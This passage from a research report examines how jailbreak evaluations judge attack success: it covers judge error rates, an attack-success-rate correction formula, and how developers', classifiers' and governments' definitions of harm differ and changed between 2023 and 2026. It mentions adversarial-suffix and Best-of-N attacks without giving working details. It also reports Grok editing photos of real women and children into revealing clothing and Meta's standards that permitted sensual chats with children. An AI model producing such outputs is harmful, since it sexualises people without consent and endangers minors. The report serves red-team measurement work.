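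*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concentration of disagreement. The researchers applied eight automatic judges to 1,040 outputs from two Llama models, which they had attacked by adding strings of characters to harmful requests. One of the researchers labelled the outputs by hand. The judges' agreement with those labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.81 for GPT-4o with written criteria. All eight judges agreed on 928 outputs, nearly all of them failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 outputs the researcher had labelled as successful attacks.

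The way a model judge is checked can also make it look better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with individual people and with those people's majority vote. Agreement was higher with the majority vote, although the texts and the models' answers were the same. A team that reports only agreement with merged labels therefore makes its judge look better than a comparison with individual people would.

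Checking a model judge is even harder when a rater thinks either answer would be reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that most rating forms still make people choose one. The gold label then partly records how people break ties, and a judge that breaks them differently looks inaccurate. The researchers tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The model that scored best on the usual check performed 34% worse, by their measure, than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers.

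### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

Model judges, like human raters, can be consistent without being right. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same chatbot answers in six languages. Many of the answers offered advice in regulated fields such as finance or helped make automated decisions about people. GPT-4o Mini's safety verdicts on these answers agreed 100% across languages. The paper reports no alpha for this result, presumably because the judge used only one label.

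A judge that calls everything safe would also agree with itself perfectly. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the same English answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. It was less consistent across languages, with 80% agreement and an alpha of 0.58, but that doesn't make its standard worse. Someone would first have to decide whether a chatbot may give financial advice. (GPT-4o Mini had also written the answers, so it was marking its own work.)

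Several judges can also agree on the wrong label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous but usually contradicted the human labels. When every other judge was wrong about an output, the remaining judge's accuracy could fall as low as 17%. Judges with similar training may make similar mistakes, and adding more of them to a panel will not correct a mistake they share.

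Sometimes a model judge applies a different standard from human raters. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 passed 27 conversations that most raters had called unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for advice and the chatbot had given an innocuous answer. GPT-4 also flagged 21 conversations that most raters had passed, 15 of which involved stereotypes or a neutral reply to a hateful remark. Google's experts had differed from the public in much the same way, so GPT-4 may have been closer to a developer's idea of safety than to the public's.

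### How judge errors change the attack success rate

A judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts by mistake. If a is the true success rate, the judge correctly counts TPR × a of all attacks and wrongly counts FPR × (1 − a). On average, therefore:

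attack success rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how equally safe systems can get different scores. In its example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the first system scores 0.46 and the second 0.60.

We can work out the judge's errors from these numbers. In 100 attacks on the first system, the judge labels 46 successful: 38 of the 50 that succeeded and 8 of the 50 that failed. On the second system, it labels 60 successful: 45 that succeeded and 15 that failed. The judge is right 80 times in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show that its mistakes are mostly misses on the first system (12 of 20) and mostly false alarms on the second (15 of 20).

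This also happens with real judges. Wan and colleagues published counts that show how two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same outputs, 520 from each model.

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in the human labels | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
| **HarmBench classifier:** successes counted | 17 | 10 |
| Failures counted by mistake | 6 | 0 |
| Attack success rate | 4.4% | 1.9% |
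| **OpenAI Moderation:** successes counted | 7 | 6 |
| Failures counted by mistake | 11 | 34 |
| Attack success rate | 3.5% | 7.7% |

By the human labels, the two models were about equally vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look safer, mainly because it missed 14 answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool made Llama-3 look less safe because it flagged 32 refusals, most of them replies to requests about bombs or other weapons. Only the second difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The human labels come from one person, and another rater might have labeled some outputs differently. But flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb is a mistake by almost any standard.

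False positives distort the measured success rate most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose that 1% of attacks succeed, and a judge catches 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes. The reported success rate will be 5.85%, and about 85% of the reported successes will be false. Attacks that make many attempts give the judge more chances to make this mistake. Best-of-N, an attack tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

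If the error rates are known, the formula also works in reverse:

a = (attack success rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction gives 0.5 for each of Chouldechova's two systems. It requires separate error rates for each model, which jailbreaking studies rarely report. It also requires a definition of success, because the "true" rate in the formula is true only by some stated criterion, such as an expert's ruling on whether an output breaks a policy.

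*DisaBench* shows how much a judge's error rates depend on that criterion. A judge that reproduced all 525 of the paper's final labels, including the fifth rater's decisions, would make no errors by those labels. If an output counted as harmful only when both original raters said so, the same judge would have a false positive rate of 12.4%, because it would flag 57 of the 458 outputs not counted as harmful. If one rater's objection were enough, it would raise no false alarms but miss 86 of the 210 harmful outputs, or 41%.

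## Do developers and standards bodies define harm alike?

A judge's error rates depend on what counts as a successful attack, and red teamers have many published definitions to choose from. Most large developers have a usage policy, and some also publish rules for outputs or release classifiers with their own lists of harm categories. Standards bodies and governments have written lists too. Many of these documents share headings, but the same output can count as harmful under one and not under another, even where the headings match.

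### Two surveys from 2024

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the usage policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Klyman read each policy line by line and found 127 distinct prohibited uses across the policies. Anthropic prohibited the most, at 69. OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere prohibited 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates prohibited six.

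The most common explicit bans were on misinformation and on harassment or abuse, each in 26 of the 30 policies. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Far fewer developers restricted political content (nine), medical advice (eight), weapons (seven) or content that promotes eating disorders (four).

More developers named misinformation than child abuse. Klyman suggests that some may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. A simpler explanation is that developers need a specific clause to ban false statements, which are often legal, but not to ban child sexual abuse material, which all 30 policies already cover by banning illegal content. A policy may therefore ban a category without naming it.

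To measure how alike the policies were, Klyman counted the categories on which each pair of developers matched, meaning that both banned the use or neither did. Some pairs matched on more than 90% of the 127 categories. But this measure has the same weakness as raw agreement between raters when harm is rare. The Technology Innovation Institute banned six uses and Together, an American company, banned seven. Even if they had no ban in common, they would match on 114 categories, or 90%, because neither mentioned those uses.

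Matches on actual bans are more informative. Anthropic and Cohere matched on fewer than 60% of categories, so they differed on at least 51. They banned 69 and 46 categories respectively, so they shared at most 32 bans, out of at least 83 that one or both had. This is an overlap of at most 39% between two companies with unusually detailed policies.

Some of that gap may come from differences in wording, because Klyman gave two clauses the same code only if their language was nearly identical. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) instead grouped similar clauses. It mapped 16 documents from nine companies and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China into one scheme. The scheme has 314 specific categories, grouped into 45 broader ones, then into 16, and then into four.

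There is less variety in the 314 categories than it may seem, because 132 of them (42%) are combinations. The researchers paired each kind of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, which produced 72 categories, and each kind of discrimination with each of 20 protected characteristics, which produced 60. The 45 broader categories give a better idea of how many separate subjects the documents cover.

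At that level, all the companies' policies covered harassment, unauthorised privacy violations, types of sensitive data and other unlawful activities. All but one covered child sexual abuse, celebrating suffering and monetised sexual content. This looks like much closer agreement than Klyman found, partly because *AIR 2024* excluded some policies as too general, including Microsoft's and Amazon's.

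The companies also agree less on the details. The researchers found 11 terms under harassment across all the policies, including bullying, trolling and cursing, but no company used more than six. Only the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, had clauses on offensive language or on disrupting social order. Only Stability AI, which is known for its image generator, specifically mentioned non-consensual nudity.

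The government lists overlapped on mostly different categories from the company lists. The paper found 23 of the 45 categories in EU rules, 23 in Chinese rules and 16 or 20 in the US executive order of October 2023 (it gives both figures). It reports seven categories common to all three governments but lists ten, including automated decision-making, misrepresentation, unfair market practices and discrimination. Only three of the ten, the two privacy categories and other unlawful activities, are also among the seven that companies covered most often.

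Governments are about as concerned as companies about child sexual abuse, though it isn't one of the ten. Criminal law generally covered it long before generative AI, so a new AI law may not need to repeat the ban. The EU total also depends heavily on which text a researcher counts. Many of the 23 categories come from recitals, the non-binding explanations at the start of an EU law. The AI Act's mandatory requirements covered only seven.

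Both surveys are now history. Companies have rewritten their policies since, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

### Three outputs under six developers' rules

Counting categories shows which subjects a policy covers, but not what it would mean for a particular output. Three examples make the differences clearer:

- an honest message that urges one named voter to support a candidate, written around what the sender knows about that voter
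- a sexually explicit short story about two invented adults
- a reply that tells a user whether to change the dose of a medicine

The table compares the rules of six developers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, and OpenAI's followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers what users do, while its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* cover what the model produces. The other two American documents are Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* and the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes the Grok models. The DeepSeek row is older than the rest because it relies on the terms that the two surveys examined in 2024.

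"No answer" means that no specific clause decides the case. A general ban on illegal use may still apply, depending on where the user lives.

| Rules | Honest campaign message to one voter | Explicit story about invented adults | Advice on a user's own medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bars it: "political campaigning" | No answer | Bars tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional; no answer for a user's own question |
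| Anthropic | Permits it by implication; bars mass messages that "conceal their artificial origin" | Bars it: "Depict or request sexual intercourse or sex acts" | Permits it if a "qualified person" reviews it first and the recipient knows that AI was used; unclear for a user's own question |
| Google, use policy | Permits it by implication; bars "misleading claims" made "in order to deceive" | Bars "sexually explicit content", with possible artistic exceptions | Permits it by implication; bars misleading claims of expertise made "in order to deceive" |
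| Google, Gemini guidelines | No answer | Bars "pornography or erotic content", but "context matters" | Bars dangerous errors, such as advice that "conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus" |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No answer | No answer; bars "sexual solicitation" | Bars the unlicensed practice of medicine |
| SpaceXSI | No answer; bars "not being transparent regarding your use of AI" | No answer | Unclear; bars "high-stakes automated decisions" about medical matters |
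| DeepSeek, 2024 terms | No answer; bars "subverting state power" | Bars some sexual content | No answer; users "bear all risks" |

Of the six, only OpenAI bans the campaign message outright. The clause sets no minimum scale, so it seems to cover a volunteer who wants help with a single email as well as a party that contacts a million people. Anthropic's and Google's election clauses are about deception, which implies that an honest message is acceptable. How the sender learned about the voter could still be a problem. For example, OpenAI also bans profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation.

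Anthropic has the strictest rule on sexual content in fiction. Its ban on depicting sex acts has no exception for literature, so on a literal reading it would cover a love scene in a serious novel. Purpose matters under Google's use policy, because its example of explicit content is material made for pornography or sexual gratification. The Gemini guidelines are based instead on what the output describes, though they also allow for artistic context. SpaceXSI's rules on sexual content protect children and real people, but don't cover fictional adults.

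The clauses on sexual content in OpenAI's usage policy concern violence, lack of consent and minors, so the policy doesn't settle whether the model should write the story. An earlier version apparently restricted such material. Klyman quotes OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which gives "inappropriate erotic content" as an example of content that violated the company's policies. For the current answer, a tester would have to look in the company's Model Spec.

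Medical advice is the hardest of the three to compare because the developers' rules apply to different people. OpenAI's clause covers someone who builds or offers a tool for others, not a patient who asks ChatGPT about a dose.

Anthropic has much more detailed rules. They cover recommendations to start, stop or adjust a treatment, "including dose", and require a qualified person to review the recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. General information about how a medicine works and help with understanding a doctor's advice are exempt. These requirements make sense for a clinic that uses Claude to advise its patients, but it's less clear how they apply to a patient using the app alone, who is both the user and the person relying on the advice.

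Google's output rules depend mainly on accuracy. The Gemini guidelines allow a correct drug dose but treat a wrong one as a violation if it could cause significant harm, which a doctor could check from the output alone. Other rules depend on whether a qualified person reviewed the output or whether the user meant to deceive anyone. A red-team record would need more than the output to show a breach of those rules.

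Meta's rules on medical advice differ between documents. The Llama 4 policy bans the unlicensed practice of medicine, which applies to people who act as doctors. The terms for the Meta AI assistant forbid users from soliciting medical advice, according to Somantix Ledger's 2026 newsletter item *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* describes internal standards, seen by Reuters, that barred the chatbot from giving definitive healthcare advice with phrases such as "I recommend". The same sentence about a dose could therefore break a rule for the user, a rule for the chatbot, both or neither, depending on the product. For Meta's newer models, terms tracked by ConductAtlas apply a separate acceptable use policy to the company's Model API.

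OpenAI's policy is stricter than Anthropic's on campaigning but less strict on sexual fiction, so these policies can't be ranked from strict to lenient. A red teamer's report that a model "produced disallowed political content" or "produced disallowed erotica" may therefore be true for one company's model and false for another's, even if the two models gave identical replies.

Even within one company, the rules may depend on who is using the model or why. OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to its restrictions, and Anthropic can agree to different limits with some government customers. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. The companies disclose that such exceptions exist, but outsiders often can't tell whether one applies.

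Some prohibited uses have little to do with harm to the public. Klyman found that six of the 30 developers banned training other models on their outputs and another 16 banned building a competing service. The current policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI still contain similar clauses. When a user breaks one of these clauses, a safety rater would probably see nothing wrong with the output.

### What safety classifiers look for

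A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or an output safe or unsafe, usually by category. Developers use classifiers to filter content, and red teamers use them to score attacks, so a classifier's category list can become the working definition of a successful attack.

The first version of Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, had six categories of harm. Llama Guard 3 and 4 have 14, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, hate, privacy, defamation, elections and abuse of tools that run code. Google's ShieldGemma, released in 2024, has only four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. IBM's Granite Guardian, from the same year, has a general category for harm and narrower ones for social bias, violence, sexual content, profanity, unethical behaviour and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It can also check whether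 an answer is supported by the documents a model was given, which concerns accuracy.

These lists would treat the three example outputs differently. Llama Guard 3 treats erotica and specialised medical advice as unsafe. Its elections category covers false information about how voting works, so an honest campaign message would pass. ShieldGemma has a category that fits the story, but none for medical advice or elections. Granite Guardian is similar, although its general harm category could cover advice that seemed dangerous.

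Llama Guard is also stricter than Meta's Llama policy, which contains no general ban on erotica or medical information. The extra strictness can be useful, since a company that runs a homework helper may want to filter out content that would be fine elsewhere, and Llama Guard lets users leave out categories they don't need. But a researcher who runs Llama Guard with every category turned on and reports each flag as a breach of Meta's policy would overstate the number of violations.

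The choice of classifier can also change an attack success rate even if the classifier makes no errors. Suppose that a tenth of the attack goals in a test ask for personal medical advice and the model always gives it. A classifier that applied Llama Guard's list perfectly would count all of those answers as successes, while one that applied ShieldGemma's list perfectly would count only the dangerous ones. Some newer classifiers apply whatever policy the user supplies instead of a fixed list, so the user has to choose the definition of harm.

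### Standards and laws

MLCommons, the consortium behind the policy used in *CourtGuard*, also runs AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark with 12 hazard categories. Some cover physical dangers, such as violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and others cover harms such as defamation, hate and privacy violations. AILuminate treats sexual content and specialised advice as contextual hazards, which may be acceptable in one product and unsuitable in another.

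The AILuminate taxonomy classifies content as hazardous without estimating how likely it is to hurt anyone. It sets a common baseline, and MLCommons expects some providers to need stricter rules. An output can therefore pass AILuminate and break a developer's policy without the two standards contradicting each other.

AILuminate and Llama Guard have very similar categories, but this isn't independent evidence that people agree about harm, because Meta based the later Llama Guard lists on earlier MLCommons work. Copying also explains some of the similarity between usage policies. Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used Meta's Llama 2 licence. BigCode, BigScience and Databricks had very similar policies, and many open developers use licences with a standard set of restrictions.

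NIST published a voluntary profile for generative AI in 2024 that lists 12 risks. Several would fit easily into a content policy, including dangerous, violent or hateful content and obscene, degrading or abusive content. The list also includes risks that would not fit as easily, such as environmental impacts, problems in how people and AI systems interact, and risks from components that a developer gets from other companies. A red teamer would learn little about a model's electricity use, for example, by examining its outputs.

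The safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is narrower. Developers of the most advanced models must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks on a similar scale. The four don't include erotica or a single wrong medical answer. The chapter concerns harm across a whole society, and other EU and national laws cover many smaller harms.

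China's list is closer to a content policy, but it has a different political basis. The 2024 *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists 31 risks that developers must address in training data and outputs. According to *AIR 2024*, these include promoting ethnic hatred and gender discrimination, which many Western policies also restrict, and subverting state power, which the American and European company policies in its survey did not mention. A Chinese national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

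Besides naming categories of harm, the Chinese requirements set minimum conditions for red-team data and acceptable levels of risk for release. The categories include inaccurate or unreliable outputs in medical services. This makes the list closer to Google's Gemini guidelines than to the 2024 DeepSeek and Baidu policies, neither of which had a clause on professional advice.

In most other respects, the two companies followed their government's rules closely. *AIR 2024* found that their policies covered over 90% of the risk categories in China's rules on generative AI services. Klyman found that both companies banned content that would undermine national unity, damage the "honor and interests of the state" or overthrow the socialist system. A joke about a political leader could therefore be a violation in Beijing but pass as ordinary satire in California. *AIR 2024* describes some of these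 requirements as censorship, so its researchers probably wouldn't want every developer to adopt the longest list.

### Lists that sort different things

Many of these mismatches arise because the documents have different purposes. Suppose a model gives a user a nerve agent recipe that leaves out an essential step and would never work.

AILuminate would probably still class the answer as hazardous, because the content is about making an indiscriminate weapon. Under OpenAI's usage policy, it matters most whether the user was trying to develop a weapon. An assessor following the EU Code would ask whether the model made a mass attack more likely, and one useless recipe would be weak evidence that it did. All three judgments could be right, because AILuminate classifies content, OpenAI's policy covers uses, and the EU Code addresses risk from the model as a whole.

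| Document | What its entries describe | An entry that would look out of place in most of the others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies | What people do with a model | Training a rival model on its outputs |
| Gemini guidelines | What a model should not produce | Inaccurate news about ongoing violence |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, AILuminate | Kinds of text or image | Abuse of tools that run code (Llama Guard) |
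| NIST profile | Risks from building and using AI, including wider consequences | Environmental impacts |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Large-scale risks from a model as a whole | Loss of control |
| China's security requirements | Risks in training data and outputs | Undermining national unity |

The surveys mixed some of these types too. *AIR 2024* treated the absence of worker disempowerment from company policies as a gap, since the US executive order did mention it. But a usage policy is poorly suited to that concern. It sets rules that an individual user can break, such as a ban on writing malware, while job losses result from the decisions of thousands of employers who may each be using the model properly. Companies could still ban particular practices, such as secret monitoring of staff, so part of the criticism is fair.

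Other differences are real disagreements about what each company is willing to have its product used for, so more precise wording wouldn't resolve them. Anthropic and SpaceXSI both wrote usage policies that covered sexual content for chatbot users, but Anthropic banned explicit fiction about adults and SpaceXSI did not. OpenAI and Anthropic also reached different decisions about honest political campaigning.

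### Categories that most lists share

Developers agree most widely on prohibiting the sexual exploitation of children. All the current American policies in the table ban it, and Llama Guard and AILuminate give it a category of its own. Serious violence, terrorism, privacy violations, fraud and help with hacking are also very common categories. Nearly all the policies cover self-harm, though SpaceXSI does so only through a ban on "critically harming" human life, including the user's own. Non-consensual sexual images have become a common category. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI all now ban them, whereas *AIR 2024* found only one company that named non-consensual nudity.

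Developers' usage policies cover hate speech less consistently than its place in research suggests. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and AILuminate all have a category for it, but the policies differ. Google bans "hatred or hate speech", and Anthropic bans inciting or promoting "hateful behavior". OpenAI names hate-based violence and harassment but not hate speech itself, and SpaceXSI doesn't mention hate. A classifier could therefore count a hateful but non-violent remark about a group, with no particular target, as a clear failure even if the remark breaks no specific clause in two of the four policies.

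Help with biological or chemical weapons is one of the few things that developers, classifiers, NIST and the EU Code all treat as a serious danger. Developers' rules on ordinary guns vary much more. OpenAI prohibits the development, procurement or use of weapons, "including conventional weapons", with no exception in that clause for legal ones. Anthropic bans designing or producing any weapon but bans buying or selling one only if it's illegal. SpaceXSI's weapons clause covers only biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction. If a licensed collector asked where to buy a legal hunting rifle, the request would violate a strict reading of OpenAI's policy, but the other two companies would have no specific rule against it.

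## How often do the definitions change?

Developers revise their usage policies roughly once a year. When a new version takes effect, some outputs become violations and others stop being violations. For example, Anthropic's rules prohibited honest campaign messages until 11 November 2026 and now permit them by implication, even though the wording and the model that wrote it could be the same.

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the revisions as yearly, though the gaps between them have ranged from 20 days to almost 15 months.

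### One campaign message, 2023 to 2026

Suppose a volunteer asks Claude to write a message to one voter in her town. A voter file shows that the voter has school-age children, so the message truthfully says that the volunteer's candidate wants to keep the local school open. The volunteer signs it with her own name.

Anthropic's 2023 policy listed political campaigning and lobbying among its prohibited business uses. The clause barred a consultancy from using Claude to write a campaign message, but it did not apply to a volunteer acting on her own.

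In the June 2024 version, Anthropic moved the ban into the standards that apply to everyone, prohibiting users from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" and from soliciting votes. The volunteer's message became a violation, with or without the detail about the children. Read literally, the clause also covered a letter to a newspaper in favour of a cycle lane. Anthropic (2024) confirmed this broad reading before that November's US elections, saying that nobody could use Claude to promote a specific candidate, party or issue.

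Anthropic had considered a broad ban appropriate because the effects of AI-generated content on democratic processes were unknown. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), users then told the company that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025, the rules instead prohibited deception, disruption of elections and voter targeting. The targeting clause, which Rijo quotes, prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Under these rules, the volunteer could have asked for a general letter supporting her candidate, but her actual message would still have been a violation because Claude had tailored it to one person's data in the voter file.

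The November 2026 version has no such clause, and it also dropped a ban on systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity. The remaining rules are about deception, in both targeted and general messages. Anthropic prohibits fake senders, hidden sponsorship, false claims about candidates and mass messages that conceal their artificial origin. The volunteer's message breaks none of these rules, but it would if a paid consultant without children had sent it as "a fellow parent".

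| Version | Honest message tailored to one voter | Honest general letter for a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Violation for a business; no specific rule for an individual | The same |
| June 2024 (two versions) | Violation | Violation |
| September 2025 | Violation | Permitted |
| November 2026 | Permitted, unless the sender broke a privacy rule to get the data | Permitted |

The tailored message has the same verdict in the second and third rows, but for different reasons. In 2024 it was a violation because it supported a candidate, and in 2025 because it used personal data. A tester who recorded only "political content, violation" could not later tell which of these findings still stood.

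### Blocks, suspicion and other changes in 2026

Anthropic also changed how it describes enforcement, according to Rijo's comparison of the old and new wording. The 2025 policy allowed the company to suspend users if it learned that they had violated the rules. The new policy allows it to act if it suspects they may have, and the possible penalties now also include warnings and limits. A suspended account is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than it used to be.

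The company made a similar change for blocked outputs. In the old policy, Anthropic stated that it might block or modify outputs when a user's input violated the rules, which made a block seem like evidence of a violation. In the new policy, Anthropic says that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". This is sensible, since a filter for dangerous biology will sometimes stop a legitimate researcher. It also means that a red teamer cannot use Anthropic's filters to decide which prompts or outputs break its policy.

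Several other changes affect particular kinds of output:

- Anthropic gathered its rules on fake accounts and influence campaigns into a new section. It includes a ban on planting content of disguised origin in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers.
- Automatically generated news no longer counts as a high-risk use. A site that published accurate AI-written stories without human review broke the 2025 requirements but does not break the new ones.
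- Anthropic added safety requirements for machines that act on Claude's outputs without human approval. For example, if Claude moves an industrial arm near people, a qualified person must be able to stop the arm at any time. The same command can therefore be a violation in one workshop and acceptable in another.
- Users may not subject the models to "sustained and needless" abuse. A red teamer who insults a model for hours to wear it down presumably has a purpose, but the policy does not define "needless".

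It is unclear whether the first item, the ban on planted sources, is a new rule. Rijo presents it as new, while Anthropic says that its policy already prohibited networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Both descriptions may be fair, because the older rules against fake personas would have covered many of these sites, but a tester would have had to argue that they applied.

Some rules barely change. The four clauses on sexually explicit content were identical in June 2024 and November 2026. Others change by a single verb. The June 2024 policy prohibited users from promoting, trivialising or *depicting* graphic violence, but by November 2026 *depicting* had become *glorifying*. A realistic battle scene in a war novel would have broken the earlier rule but not the later one.

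### OpenAI's policies and its Model Spec

OpenAI's published changelog for its usage policies has 14 entries, from February 2021 to October 2026. The oldest clarified that developers could not build tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts. It would be odd to report such a tool as a safety failure now. Nine entries date from 2021 and 2022, and only five from the four years since. This does not necessarily mean the rules have become more stable, because a recent entry can cover changes to many clauses.

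The entry for 29 October 2025 mentions only a universal set of policies across OpenAI's products. That version barred people from using the services to give "tailored advice that requires a license", for example on law or medicine, without involving a licensed professional. The law firm Baker Donelson's alert *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* listed the clause among the key changes. Viral posts went further and announced a new ban. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*, OpenAI executives replied that the model's behaviour had not changed and that ChatGPT could still give general medical and legal information.

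The executives' answer left the clause's meaning unclear. Someone who asked ChatGPT whether to double a dose and got a personal recommendation had arguably used the service for what the clause described. In November 2026, OpenAI rewrote the clause to cover people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. A red teamer who reported the dose recommendation as a violation in early 2026 had a reasonable case. The same report would be much weaker now, although the medical risk is the same.

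Other clauses became stricter. OpenAI's October 2025 policy required approval for national security and intelligence uses. The current policy adds law enforcement, so a police force that wants help summarising witness statements now appears to need approval. The rule on automating high-stakes *decisions* without human review now covers high-stakes *actions*, including transactions and submissions. An AI agent that files an insurance claim has made a submission even if it hasn't made a decision.

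The Model Spec changes more often than the usage policies. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024 and had revised it several times by the end of 2025. The first version ruled out erotica by default, along with other material unsuitable for a workplace. The February 2025 version still restricted erotica but made exceptions for creative and other suitable contexts. A sex scene between two invented adults in a novel could therefore violate the first version but comply with the later one.

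### Different rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI updated the Model Spec with principles for users aged 13 to 17. They call for more caution than with adults in areas such as romantic role-play. The usage policy has also become more detailed about minors. The 2025 version listed sexual exploitation, dieting advice and dangerous challenges together. The 2026 version separates child sexual abuse from the rules on teenagers' own use of the products, which cover matters such as graphic content and body shaming.

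The definition changed again within weeks. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes safeguards that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT would give users it believed were under 18 less practical information about weapons, even if they showed no sign of violent intent, and would give all users less detail about past mass attacks.

An explanation of how to clean a rifle could therefore be acceptable for an adult but a failure for a 15-year-old. OpenAI relies partly on predicting age, so a tester would need to know what age the system had assigned to the account. If the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager may get a reply that is acceptable only for adults. The fault would then lie in the age prediction, and retraining the model to answer differently would not fix it.

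### When the pressure comes from outside

Companies also change rules because outsiders object. In August 2025, a Reuters article that Dawn republished described Meta's internal chatbot standards. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages. It allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, though it prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

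Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Later that month, after US senators criticized the company, Meta announced it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

The company's explanation leaves it unclear whether this was a change of policy or the correction of a mistake, but the difference hardly matters for labelling. Raters would have passed a flirtatious reply to a 14-year-old under the old standards and failed it under the new ones. Many parents would have objected to the reply in either month. High agreement among Meta's raters would have shown only that they were applying the document consistently, and outsiders could not have challenged the document because they had never seen it.

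Sexualised images of real people led to a public dispute and then to a law. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often did so in public replies. xAI, as SpaceXSI was then called, already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but most definitions of pornography do not cover a picture of an adult in a bikini. The harm came largely from the lack of consent, and a rater cannot tell from an image whether the person consented.

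X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations the same month. The new rule was easier to apply than the old one because a rater could check whether the picture showed a real person and what that person was wearing, without deciding whether it was pornographic.

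The EU then banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to its AI Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies can loosen their own policies at any time, but they cannot exempt their users in Europe from this ban.

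When Anthropic changed its campaign rule, it decided that some outputs it had prohibited were acceptable. Meta and X, by contrast, had allowed outputs that much of the public already considered harmful, and they moved their rules towards that view.

### Clarification or change?

Developers tend to describe revisions as clarifications. Anthropic says this of most of its 2026 updates, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) uses the word for its changes on model training, young people and high-stakes uses. Readers can check this description by applying the old and new texts to the same outputs. If an output clearly passes under one text and clearly fails under the other, the revision changed the substance of the rule.

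By this test, Anthropic's June 2024 revision did more than clarify. A private volunteer who was free to write a campaign message in May would have broken the rules by writing the same message in mid-June. Yet Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* presented the revision as giving "greater clarity" on the meaning of lobbying and campaigning, and its *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, a summary for users, mentioned more detail about who the policy covered but not elections.

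Anthropic's 2025 explanation of its high-risk requirements is better supported. It said it was only clarifying that the requirements applied to outputs for consumers and not to dealings between businesses. The June 2024 text had already limited mandatory human review to content for consumers or the public and to decisions about individuals, so few verdicts should have changed.

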